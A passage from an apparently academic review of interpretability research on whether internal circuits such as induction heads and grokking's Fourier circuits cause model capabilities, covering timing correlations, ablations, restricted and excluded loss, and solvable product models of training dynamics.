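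Most of the agreement found after differencing reflects changes that many components went through together. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own ablation curve with the median curve for the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50. With the curve of a randomly chosen other component, it was 0.26. However, 82% of the components tracked their own ablation curve somewhat better than these substitutes.

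Differencing removes a steady trend but not a sudden change that affects much of the network at once, which is the main rival explanation for induction heads. More timing studies could use the mismatched pairing as a check. If a circuit's curve matches unrelated capabilities as well as it matches the one it supposedly produces, the match is not evidence of a specific link between the circuit and that capability. The changes between checkpoints may also cover unequal amounts of training. Adjacent Pythia checkpoints, for example, are one step apart at the start of training and 1,000 steps apart later.

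### Comparing one run with another

Besides comparing curves from the same run, researchers can also train many models and test whether those that form a circuit earlier have different capabilities from those that form it later or not at all.

Batch size and context size largely determine when induction heads emerge. But when Aoyama and colleagues selected training text with more repeated pairs of tokens, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply, while the start of the rise did not shift significantly. Dating emergence by when the score crosses a threshold would probably have given an earlier date for the steeper rise. The researchers also trained 60 models on artificial text and found that whether the heads formed at all depended on how often tokens recurred and, more strongly, on how reliably the same token followed them. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, the heads never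 formed, however often tokens recurred.

They then compared when the heads emerged with the final loss. They trained every model on 1 billion tokens and tested it on 64-token chunks, so that no model had more context than another. As they raised the batch size from 4 to 512, with the context size fixed at 1,024 tokens, the heads emerged after fewer updates, though the number of updates changed little above a batch size of 128. The final loss fell until the batch size reached 64, and then rose.

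Induction heads that form earlier go with a better model among the smaller batch sizes and a worse one among the larger, so the apparent relationship depends on which sizes a researcher tries. Both patterns may have nothing to do with the heads, because batch size affects both when they form and the model's loss. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that, beyond some point, a larger batch barely improves each update but leaves fewer updates in a fixed amount of text.

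Comparisons between finished models have a different weakness, since they can miss a link that is visible during training. Chen and colleagues examined 25 published BERT models trained from different random seeds and found no significant correlation between how closely a model's attention followed grammar and how well it did on grammar tests. In each of their own training runs, though, grammatical attention jumped shortly before grammar performance improved. These results could both be true if the attention structure only has to reach a certain level, as Chen and colleagues suggest elsewhere, and all 25 finished models are above it. The missing correlation would then be only weak evidence against the timing argument.

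The largest comparison of this kind shows that an association need not be causal. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could classify all the training data correctly either by counting (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) or by checking that the brackets nest properly. The two rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which the models saw only in a later test. The models varied in depth, number of heads and weight decay, with 15 combinations of starting weights and data order for each setting. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training.

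In some models, certain attention heads tracked the places where a string breaks the nesting rule. Models whose heads did this on ordinary strings were more likely to apply the rule to the new strings. This association also held among two-layer models and among three-layer models taken separately, so differences in depth do not fully explain it, although one-layer models have no such heads and never learn the rule.

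Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. If the heads carried out the nesting rule, this should have made the models follow it less often, and it did in models whose heads always attended to the violations. But most of the models with nesting-related heads had another type, which switched between attending to violations and non-violations depending on how the string ended. Where heads of this type were active on the new strings, ablation made the models follow the nesting rule more often, even though the presence of these heads predicted that a model would follow it. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would use, but ablating it left the behaviour essentially unchanged.

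Li and colleagues see this as encouraging for prediction, since an attention pattern can reliably indicate what a model will do without causing it. But it weakens arguments from timing, because a structure can accompany a behaviour across hundreds of runs and still be a by-product of learning it, which is one of the explanations they propose for the second type of head.

### What repetition can and cannot rule out

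Biderman and colleagues hold that researchers can be confident in a link between a mechanism and a behaviour once they have confirmed it throughout training and across different settings. Their leading example is induction heads, and they cite Chen and colleagues' work and Li and colleagues' 270 models as confirming such links. They are right that the field relies too much on single cases. Most circuit studies examine one model, often at one checkpoint, and the findings may depend on that model's random seed or training data.

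Repeating the experiment addresses these problems well. If the circuit and the capability still appear together with new seeds, chance is a poor explanation. Getting the same result on new datasets rules out one unusual stretch of text as the cause. Saving checkpoints at different steps can reveal a match that existed only because of the original schedule.

But "link" is a weak word, as Li and colleagues' ablations show, and repetition leaves several ways for a link to arise without the circuit causing the capability. It cannot exclude a common cause that every run shares, and varying the settings may even strengthen the illusion. Suppose that the dates of the circuit and the capability both depend on the general pace of learning, s, plus small independent variations:

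date of circuit = s + e₁ and date of capability = s + e₂.

If e₁ and e₂ have the same variance, the correlation between the two dates across runs is

var(s) / (var(s) + var(e)).

Some settings, such as batch size, change the overall pace of training. The more this pace varies between runs, the closer the correlation between when the circuit forms and when the capability appears gets to 1, even if the circuit contributes nothing to the capability. To test whether the circuit contributes, an experimenter would need to change when it forms without changing the overall pace.

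Repeating the training run also does not settle the direction of influence, since a capability that regularly led to a circuit would produce the same matches in timing. Any flaw in the metric will also recur in every run. Later experiments, which removed the training signal for copying, indicate that the token-loss difference mostly tracks copying. If so, it should rise with induction heads in any ordinary language model, and more runs would not make it a measure of few-shot learning.

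## Grokking: a circuit that forms before test performance improves

Induction heads and the gain from context appear so close together in training that researchers can barely tell from saved checkpoints which comes first. In grokking, a network's performance on unseen examples jumps long after it has fitted its training examples, and a circuit and the capability it supports can appear thousands of updates apart. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump in 2022, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks.

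Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether the network memorised its examples first and discovered the general rule only when test performance jumped, as the test curve alone would suggest. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they worked out which rule a finished network had learned, then measured how well earlier versions of the same network could apply it.

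### Addition as rotation

The task is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. For each pair it produces 113 logits, one raw score for each possible answer. The probability of an answer is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all 113 answers. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single update computed on the whole training set, with weight decay shrinking the weights throughout.

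The finished network adds numbers by turning them into angles. Take a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding, which is the network's first encoding of each number, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each number becomes a point on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values together to get the angle of the sum:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
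 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
 This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, since a whole number of turns makes no difference to a cosine.

A single frequency doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well. An answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 with k = 14, but it scores −0.990 with k = 35, so adding the two cosines rules it out. The study's main network adds five cosines, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

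The evidence that the finished network works this way is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one key frequency from the logits, the loss rose considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. They also found that keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

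So the circuit is necessary and very nearly sufficient, a standard that circuits in language models rarely meet. This establishes which mechanism the trained network uses, but not when the circuit formed or how its formation was related to the jump in test performance.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two measurements they could apply at any point in training. For both, they first rewrite the logits, over all pairs of inputs, as a sum of waves of different frequencies.

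- **Restricted loss** keeps a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, and deletes the rest. It is low when the Fourier circuit could solve the task alone.
- **Excluded loss** deletes the key frequencies and keeps the rest, and uses only the training pairs. It is low when the network could still answer those pairs from memory.

The division works because memorised answers have no regular period. They should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so deleting five frequencies hardly affects them.

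A constructed example shows what these measures can detect that the training loss cannot. Suppose that, for some training pair, the correct answer always has a logit of 8 and the 112 wrong answers have logits of 0. The probability of the correct answer is then e⁸/(e⁸ + 112), or 96%, and the loss is 0.04. Suppose also that the 8 is the sum of a memorised part and a Fourier part. If an ablation leaves a correct logit of z, the loss is

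ln(1 + 112e^(−z)).

| Memorised part | Fourier part | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4.73 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.04 | 1.88 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.04 | 4.73 | 0.04 |

The training loss depends only on the network's total output, so it stays at 0.04 while the network replaces one method with another. Excluded loss rises to the level of random guessing as the memorised part disappears.

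Test loss can still be high in the middle row, even though the Fourier part alone would do fairly well on any pair. On a pair that the network has never seen, the memorised part has no stored answer to contribute, and it may well favour a wrong one. Training does nothing to correct this, because the pair is not in the training data. If the memorised part gives one wrong answer a logit of 10, against 5 for the correct answer, the loss is

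ln(1 + e⁵ + 111e⁻⁵) ≈ 5.0,

which is worse than guessing. If it gives the wrong answer a logit of only 3, the loss is about 0.6. The network's answer becomes correct once the Fourier logit is the larger of the two, so a gradual change in their relative strength can produce an abrupt rise in test accuracy.

### Three phases

In the main training run, Nanda and colleagues found three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
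|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

Test loss drops during cleanup, after the network has spent 8,000 epochs moving from memorised answers to the Fourier circuit. The most abrupt internal changes during cleanup are a sharp fall in the sum of the squared weights and a concentration of the weights on a few frequencies, both signs that the memorised solution is disappearing. These changes are probably the immediate reason test performance improves. But a researcher who looked only for internal changes that coincided with the improvement would have concluded that the network discovered the rule during cleanup, and overlooked the long period in which the circuit formed.

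Circuit formation and cleanup are not cleanly separated at epoch 9,400. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the circuit was still improving while test loss dropped. The measurements support the claim that much of the circuit was in place before the jump in test performance, but not that it was finished. Four more runs from different random starting weights went through the same phases. All five runs finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied.

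The delay also depends on the amount of training data. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% of the pairs or more, the network generalised at once. On 10% or 20%, it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which trains on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, also reports that larger fractions remove the delay. The networks that generalised at once also used the Fourier algorithm. In those runs the circuit presumably formed just as test loss fell, so matching dates would have correctly linked the circuit to generalisation.

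### Hidden progress in a simpler task

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found similar hidden changes in a task where they could explain them mathematically. Each input is a random string of bits, and its label depends on whether a few particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The network must learn which bits matter. If 3 of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a guess that gets two of the three right predicts the label no better than chance. Networks typically perform at chance for most of training and then solve the problem quickly.

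Barak and colleagues found evidence against the idea that this is blind search eventually getting lucky, although it looks that way. Blind search would sometimes succeed very early, but in a million runs they saw none that finished far ahead of the typical one. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

Their explanation is that the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, already differs slightly at the start between the bits that matter and the bits that don't. Training amplifies this difference step by step, long before accuracy improves. They proved this for certain kinds of network and starting weights. They also observed it in experiments by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew throughout the plateau.

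A long flat stretch in the test curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing relevant is happening inside the network. It is also a reason to distrust arguments that a circuit must have formed when performance changed.

### What the two measures establish

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as a quantity computed from the state of training that predicts how long the network will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues instead require a metric that changes more smoothly than performance, comes before the phase change and is causally linked to it. Tracking a measure across saved checkpoints cannot by itself establish that causal link.

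Restricted and excluded loss don't meet the predictive standard. Nanda and colleagues say they had no general way to tell in advance when test performance would jump. They could see the circuit growing, but they didn't know how much it had to grow before the jump.

They also needed the finished network to compute either measure. They read the key frequencies off its output weights, and runs from other random starts produced different sets of three or four. There are 56 distinct frequencies and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them, so nobody could have computed restricted loss at epoch 5,000 without first training to the end. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is retrospective in this way.

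Using hindsight to choose the frequencies that the finished network relies on guarantees that restricted loss will end up low. The interesting result is that restricted loss starts falling thousands of epochs before test loss, which this choice doesn't guarantee. Nanda and colleagues also tried a version of excluded loss that removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest result, and the curves looked broadly similar. This version doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, though one would still have to know that it will use frequencies at all.

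Weight decay is a bigger problem for any causal reading, because it appears to drive both circuit formation and cleanup. The sum of squared weights falls in both phases. Without weight decay, the network did not grok and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that it never formed the circuit. Reducing the strength of weight decay from 1 to 0.3 delayed grokking, and raising it to 3 brought it forward. (Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also led to grokking, so weight decay is not the only regulariser that works.)

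These runs vary weight decay, the suspected common cause, and don't directly change the circuit. The results would look the same whether the circuit's formation made cleanup possible or weight decay caused each of them separately. There is a good argument for the first possibility. If weight decay removed the memorised answers before the network had another way to produce them, training loss would rise, and training would put them back. I think most people who work through the example will find that convincing, but it is an argument about optimisation that neither the dates nor the weight-decay runs test.

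Nanda and colleagues also did not show that the Fourier algorithm is the only way the network could have learned addition. Every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised used some version of it, but they never blocked it to see whether training would find a substitute.

### Predictions from circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, set out to explain why a network would exchange one working solution for another. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

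loss on the training data + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights),

where α is the strength of the decay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. In the worked example, moving the logit of 8 from the memorised part to the Fourier part leaves the training loss at 0.04. If the Fourier part needs smaller weights to produce the same logit, the move lowers the total. The delay arises because the network learns the efficient circuit more slowly. When Varma and colleagues simulated two competing circuits as simple lookup tables, giving them equal learning speeds removed the delay. Making the general solution less efficient kept the test loss high throughout.

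The theory also predicts a critical dataset size below which memorising is the more efficient solution. A memorising circuit needs larger weights to keep its logits high with each additional training pair, whereas the Fourier circuit handles new pairs without larger weights.

Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network could lose the general rule after learning it, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs, which gave perfect test accuracy, and then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, although the networks had seen no new examples. The fall began at the same dataset size across a range of weight-decay strengths, also as predicted, because weight-decay strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

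They also suggested that near the critical size a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and reach only middling test accuracy after the usual delay. At least 6 of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs clearly showed this semi-grokking, and one of them reached a test accuracy of 83%. The theory permits semi-grokking without requiring it, so this is weaker support than the ungrokking result.

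Ungrokking is better evidence about causes than the timing of any event in training. Varma and colleagues changed the training data and predicted how test accuracy would change and what would not affect it. Their intervention acts on the competition between circuits, not on the Fourier circuit alone. But if the circuit and the capability had only coincided in timing, there would be no reason to expect the network to lose the rule when memorising needs smaller weights.

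One of Nanda and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with the theory. Their networks never generalised on addition modulo 53 with a weight decay of 1, but did with a weight decay of 5. If the strength of the decay doesn't affect which circuit wins, the networks with weaker decay may have needed more training time. Varma and colleagues consider the theory's biggest limitation to be that it doesn't account for grokking without weight decay, which other researchers have observed. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar regularising effect.

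### From addition to other groups

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) applied the method to other mathematical groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Chughtai et al. found that networks represent the two input elements as matrices, multiply them, and compare the product with each possible answer. Addition modulo 113 is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

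Measured by restricted and excluded loss, training again went through memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, and test performance jumped during cleanup. Chughtai and colleagues describe the phases as "partially overlapping", which also fits the original results.

Their networks also show that a circuit may not form at a single time. A group usually has several suitable families of matrices, and a network can build a separate circuit from each. In the main network for reorderings, a circuit that tracks only whether a reordering is odd or even appeared around epoch 250, and a more informative one appeared around epoch 50,000. Removing the early circuit's contribution to the logits raised the loss only to 0.0006, while removing the later one's raised it to 7.23. Dating "the circuit" by its first visible part would therefore give a date almost 50,000 epochs too early. In another run, two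 circuits formed at different times and produced two separate jumps. Which circuits a network learned, and in what order, varied with its random starting weights.

### Later accounts of the phases

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the three-phase account and treats it as an example of a network moving from memorising to understanding. According to two papers from 2026, the circuit begins to form earlier.

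He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a two-layer network without attention, trained on addition modulo 23. They also divide training into three stages, but theirs are memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. Fourier components already grow during memorisation. Each neuron contains many of them, and together they form an imperfect solution that overfits. Test loss then drops sharply while weight decay prunes all but the strongest frequency in each neuron. In the final stage, test accuracy rises slowly towards 100%.

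This account agrees with Nanda and colleagues that test loss falls as weight decay removes unhelpful components. It differs on the period before that fall, because here the network starts building Fourier components while it memorises. The overall size of the weights also keeps growing during the sharp drop in test loss, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network it shrinks. The setups differ enough that both accounts may be right about their own networks. He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs, and their network treats a + b and b + a identically, so memorising the answer to one also gives it the answer to the other. Memorisation alone would therefore give correct answers for about three-quarters of the test pairs, which makes overall test accuracy a poor guide to when this network learned the rule.

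He and colleagues also partly answer the complaint about hindsight. In a version of the task with small random starting weights and every pair in the training set, they found that the starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. It tends to be one that starts out strong, with its input and output waves already nearly aligned. In principle, a researcher could therefore pick the frequencies to track before training begins.

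*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) makes the stronger claim that grokking merely "sharpens" an algorithm the network already has. The study examines MLPs whose input weights resemble square waves and extracts each wave's phase, or how far it is shifted along the number line. Idealised networks built from these phases performed well even when the original networks had not yet generalised. In one case, heavy noise in the training labels had kept the original networks at 0.40% accuracy, while the rebuilt ones reached 95.8%.

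That is strong evidence that the right phases are present early. It is weaker evidence that the network was already using them to add, because the idealised versions replace the network's own messy waves with clean ones. Restricted loss is a stricter test in this respect, since it deletes parts of the network's output without replacing them with anything better.

All of these networks train repeatedly on the same small set of examples, and Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to the training of large language models. One of Nanda and colleagues' smaller experiments connects grokking with induction heads. They trained a two-layer transformer to continue repeated stretches of random tokens. When it saw new sequences at every step, training and test loss fell together in one sharp drop as induction heads formed. With only 512 training sequences,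 it memorised them first and generalised later. Language models mostly see fresh text, which is closer to the first condition, so there is less reason to expect a long delay between the formation of induction heads and their effect on the loss.

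## Mathematical models of why separate parts of a network change together

The two heads of an induction circuit form close together in training, and neither does much for induction without the other. Researchers have built models, some simple enough to solve by hand, in which interdependent parts like these stall for a long time and then change all at once. In the simplest models, the equations give the result of any intervention, so researchers don't have to infer causes from timing.

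### Two factors that only help together

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, start from a toy model that Jermyn and Shlegeris proposed in 2022. In its simplest form the network has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and the loss depends only on their product:

loss = ½(1 − ab)².

Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow, the rates of change are

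da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Each rate is proportional to the other number. While b is close to zero, changing a hardly affects the loss, so a hardly moves, and the same goes for b while a is small. Once either grows, it speeds up the other. If the two start out equal, their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(1 − u),

which gives an S-shaped curve. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) had already derived this curve for networks whose layers only multiply and add. From a starting value of 0.0001, the product reaches one half at t = ½ ln(9,999) ≈ 4.6. It needs 3.5 units of time to get to 0.1, and only another 2.2 to get from there to 0.9.

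The plateau comes from the point where a and b are both zero. Both rates are zero there, so a network that started exactly at that point would never leave it. Raising both numbers by a small amount ε lowers the loss by about ε², while raising one and lowering the other by ε increases it by about as much. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a saddle point. Networks usually start with small random weights, so this one starts close to the saddle.

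The two numbers also have to reach their final values together. Both a² and b² change at the rate 2ab(1 − ab), so the difference between them stays constant. If a starts at 0.02 and b at 0.005, they end up within about 0.0002 of each other. A researcher with checkpoints would see a, b and the loss all change in the same window, and would be right to connect them. Setting b to zero in the trained network destroys the capability, and holding it at zero throughout training prevents the capability from developing.

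### A third factor

Singh and colleagues extended the model to three vectors to help interpret experiments in which they clamped parts of an induction circuit during training. With single numbers in place of vectors, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and a grows at the rate bc(1 − abc). Early in training, this rate is close to bc, the product of two small numbers. The table shows when abc reaches three levels if every number still being learned starts at 0.01.

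| Still learning | Reaches 0.1 | Reaches 0.5 | Reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| a and b, with c fixed at 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| a alone, with b and c fixed at 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The third factor makes the wait before the jump almost thirty times longer but hardly changes how long the jump takes. Singh and colleagues proved that the zero point is still a saddle with three factors. Near it, the loss changes only on the order of ε³, which is much less than ε² when ε is small, and they argue that each further factor makes the saddle harder to escape. With b and c fixed, the plateau disappears. The remaining number's distance to the target shrinks by a constant fraction in each unit of time, which gives a smooth exponential curve.

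Measurements on checkpoints from an ordinary run cannot recover that smooth curve. Singh and colleagues tried to isolate *a* by substituting the correct values of *b* and *c* at each checkpoint and recording the loss. The loss still changed abruptly, because *a* had stalled in that run until *b* and *c* grew. They therefore call progress measures correlational, even those computed with an ablation at every checkpoint.

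A product model also fits what is known about the training data behind induction heads. In one experiment in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, influential text samples from other stages of training were moved into the window where the heads form. Whichever stage they came from, these samples promoted the heads better than random samples did. In the product model, the target never changes, and the jump comes from the values the weights have reached, so no special data is needed to trigger it.

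Abrupt change can also come from softmax attention, which the product model leaves out. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed the first half of the induction circuit, a head that copies the previous token. Their theory predicts which attention pattern a given number of training examples favours, but does not address whether training would find it. In softmax attention, the standard kind, a head's attention weights must add up to one, and the favoured pattern switches abruptly at about 300 examples in their setup. With linear attention, which lacks that constraint, the network first learns to attend to all tokens equally and then shifts gradually towards copying. They confirmed the predictions in networks trained in the ordinary way.

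### Two products that share a factor

The product model can also produce a misleading match in timing. Suppose that a network has two skills to learn and that both use the same early component, a. Component b completes the first skill and c the second:

loss = ½(1 − ab)² + ½(1 − ac)².

The rates of change are now

da/dt = b(1 − ab) + c(1 − ac), db/dt = a(1 − ab) and dc/dt = a(1 − ac).

Let both products start at 0.0001, with a² = 2b². Since b and c start equal and follow the same rule, they stay equal, and a² stays at twice b² because it grows twice as fast. Writing u for either product,

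du/dt = 2√2 × u(1 − u),

so both reach one half at t = ln(9,999)/(2√2) ≈ 3.3. Anyone who compared the growth of c with performance on the first skill would find a perfect match.

Yet c does not carry out the first skill, because removing c from the trained network leaves ab at 1. The skill would also have developed without c, because ab still reaches one half, at about t = 4.6, when an experimenter holds c at zero throughout training.

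The claim that c's formation caused the improvement in the first skill is harder to judge, because c did make that improvement happen earlier, at t = 3.3 instead of 4.6. As c grows, it makes a grow faster, and a larger a speeds up b. An experimenter who blocked c and saw the delay might wrongly conclude that the first skill uses c. Holding a at 1 from the start would reveal the mistake, because ab then reaches one half at about t = 0.7 whatever happens to c. Fixing a in this way is an experimental version of Reichenbach's test for a common cause.

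In a language model, *a* could be the general ability to combine layers, which Olsson and colleagues proposed as a rival explanation. It could also be more specific, such as a previous-token head that feeds both an induction head and another useful head.

### An induction head made of three numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to a small transformer. The network receives a list of N items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each. Each layer's output is concatenated with its input instead of being added to it, which keeps the two from interfering.

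If each item is a vector of D numbers, the network has 28D² weights, or 28,672 when D is 32. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, however large D is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the item, label or position vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the average gradient cannot depend on any particular direction in the vector space, so each block of a weight matrix can take only a very simple form, and 19 coefficients describe the whole network. Networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent ended up with the predicted structure.

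Only three of the 19 coefficients grew large, and together they make an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it, like a previous-token head.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that now carries a matching item.
- γ copies that label to the output.

Muşat and colleagues then disabled the other 16 coefficients throughout training. The induction head still formed, slightly sooner, and the loss fell in much the same way. The experiment shows that neither result required the 16 coefficients, which a plot of all 19 curves could not have established. It doesn't show whether the 16 could have solved the task another way if α, β and γ had been disabled instead.

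For the three-coefficient network, the loss has an exact formula under some further assumptions, including that the input vectors are all at right angles to each other and that the final item always repeats the last one in the list. In this formula, γ can start growing alone, at a rate of about 1/N, because an untrained attention layer averages over everything in the context, and that average contains a little of the right label. The three coefficients therefore do not form a pure product. If they did, a network that started with all of them at zero would stay there. The rate for β includes γ as a factor, and the rate for α includes both γ and β, so the proof gives a fixed order in which γ grows first, then β, then α.

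The first step barely changes the loss. While α and β are zero, γ can lower the loss only from 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.97 for 16 pairs. A part that the later drop depends on can therefore be in place well before the drop. The time until γ passes 0.5 grows in proportion to N, while for β and α it grows with N², so for long lists, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time until the complete induction head forms. In their experiments, Muşat and colleagues lowered the threshold for β and α from 0.5 to 0.1 to make the gap between them easier to see.

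### Simpler solutions that come first

In the 2013 analysis, each component of a task has a strength s, and its product of weights rises from a small value u₀ to reach half its final size at

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s).

With u₀ = 0.0001, a component of strength 1 gets there at time 4.6 and one of strength 0.5 at time 8.5. The loss falls in steps, with a plateau before each. Barez and colleagues call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training passes close to one saddle point after another and learns a more complex solution each time. They add that its connection to how attention heads specialise is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

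The formula treats the components as independent, but an early solution can also get in the way of a later one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two or three different symbols. Each sequence had its own randomly drawn table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, so the network had to work out the table from the sequence itself. If there are k symbols, and symbol i has been followed by another symbol N times so far, c of them by symbol j, the best estimate of the chance that j comes next after i is

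(c + 1) / (N + k).

With three symbols, seven cases out of ten give an estimate of 8/13, or about 62%. Computing this requires a version of an induction head that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

The networks learned the task in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. Then, for a long time, they predicted from how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence (the unigram solution). The loss dropped quickly when they switched to counting pairs (the bigram solution). Networks with one layer never reached the bigram solution.

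To test whether the unigram solution helps or hinders learning the final one, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that overall frequencies carried no information. Networks trained on these data learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. In the original preprint, they write that the simpler solution "may delay" the final one, and the later workshop abstract of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* drops the "may". Some caution still seems right, because the new data may have been easier in another way. With two symbols, for example, overall frequencies are uninformative only if each symbol is equally likely to switch to the other, so the table of transition probabilities can be described by one number instead of two.

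Either way, the experiment is evidence against assuming that each stage of training causes the next. In ordinary training, the networks learned the unigram solution before the bigram solution, but they didn't need the first to learn the second.

### Several phases with different circuits

The network solves the tasks described so far by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol or item. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which that method fails. Three possible tasks each pair the same 64 items with labels in a different way. The network sees four items with their labels, all from one task, and then a new item. It has to infer which task applies and recall the new item's label under that task. This is a small version of what an abstractive task requires.

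A two-layer transformer with one head per layer went through three phases:

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | the new item attends to itself | the new item attends to itself |
| about 75% | the new item attends to the labels | the new item attends to itself |
| 100% | each label attends to its own item | the new item attends to the labels |

In the first phase, the network ignores the examples and guesses one of the labels it has memorised for the item. In the last phase, it uses complete item-label pairs to identify the task.

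In the middle phase, the network works by elimination. Minegishi and colleagues derived how accurate elimination can be in a simplified version with two tasks, K items and K labels, where the new item has two candidate labels. If one of them appears among the four examples, it belongs to a different item, so the other must be correct. This happens with probability p = 4/(K − 1). Otherwise the network has to guess, so its overall accuracy is (1 + p)/2, which is 79% for eight items and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to the middle phase's attention patterns matched this prediction almost perfectly. That match is much better evidence that the circuit produces this level of accuracy than the fact that the two appeared together.

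The derivation also shows how a phase can be missing from the accuracy curve. As K grows, elimination helps less, and in the main task with 128 or 256 items the middle plateau disappears. Adding a second head also hid the phases. One head specialised in the memorised answers while the other learned to use the examples, and accuracy rose smoothly although the attention patterns still changed abruptly. Conversely, Barez and colleagues point out that many heads can develop induction-like behaviour gradually and still produce a sharp change in performance when their contributions add up.

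In the final circuit, the first layer attaches each item to its label, a step that an induction circuit also needs. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that even simple copying could therefore contribute to the ability to infer a task. The shared step could also correspond to *a* in the common-cause example, so that neither copying nor task inference could develop until it had formed. In that case, induction heads might appear at the same time as few-shot ability even if neither circuit's second layer depended on the other's.

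### From a small model to a language model

In a simplified model, researchers can prove what they would have to guess from timing alone. Muşat and colleagues can write the loss as a function of α, β and γ, so they can calculate what each contributes to the fall in loss and what would happen without it. This shows why the loss falls in networks that meet the assumptions, but not whether it falls for the same reason in a large language model. There are signs that some of these results don't carry over.

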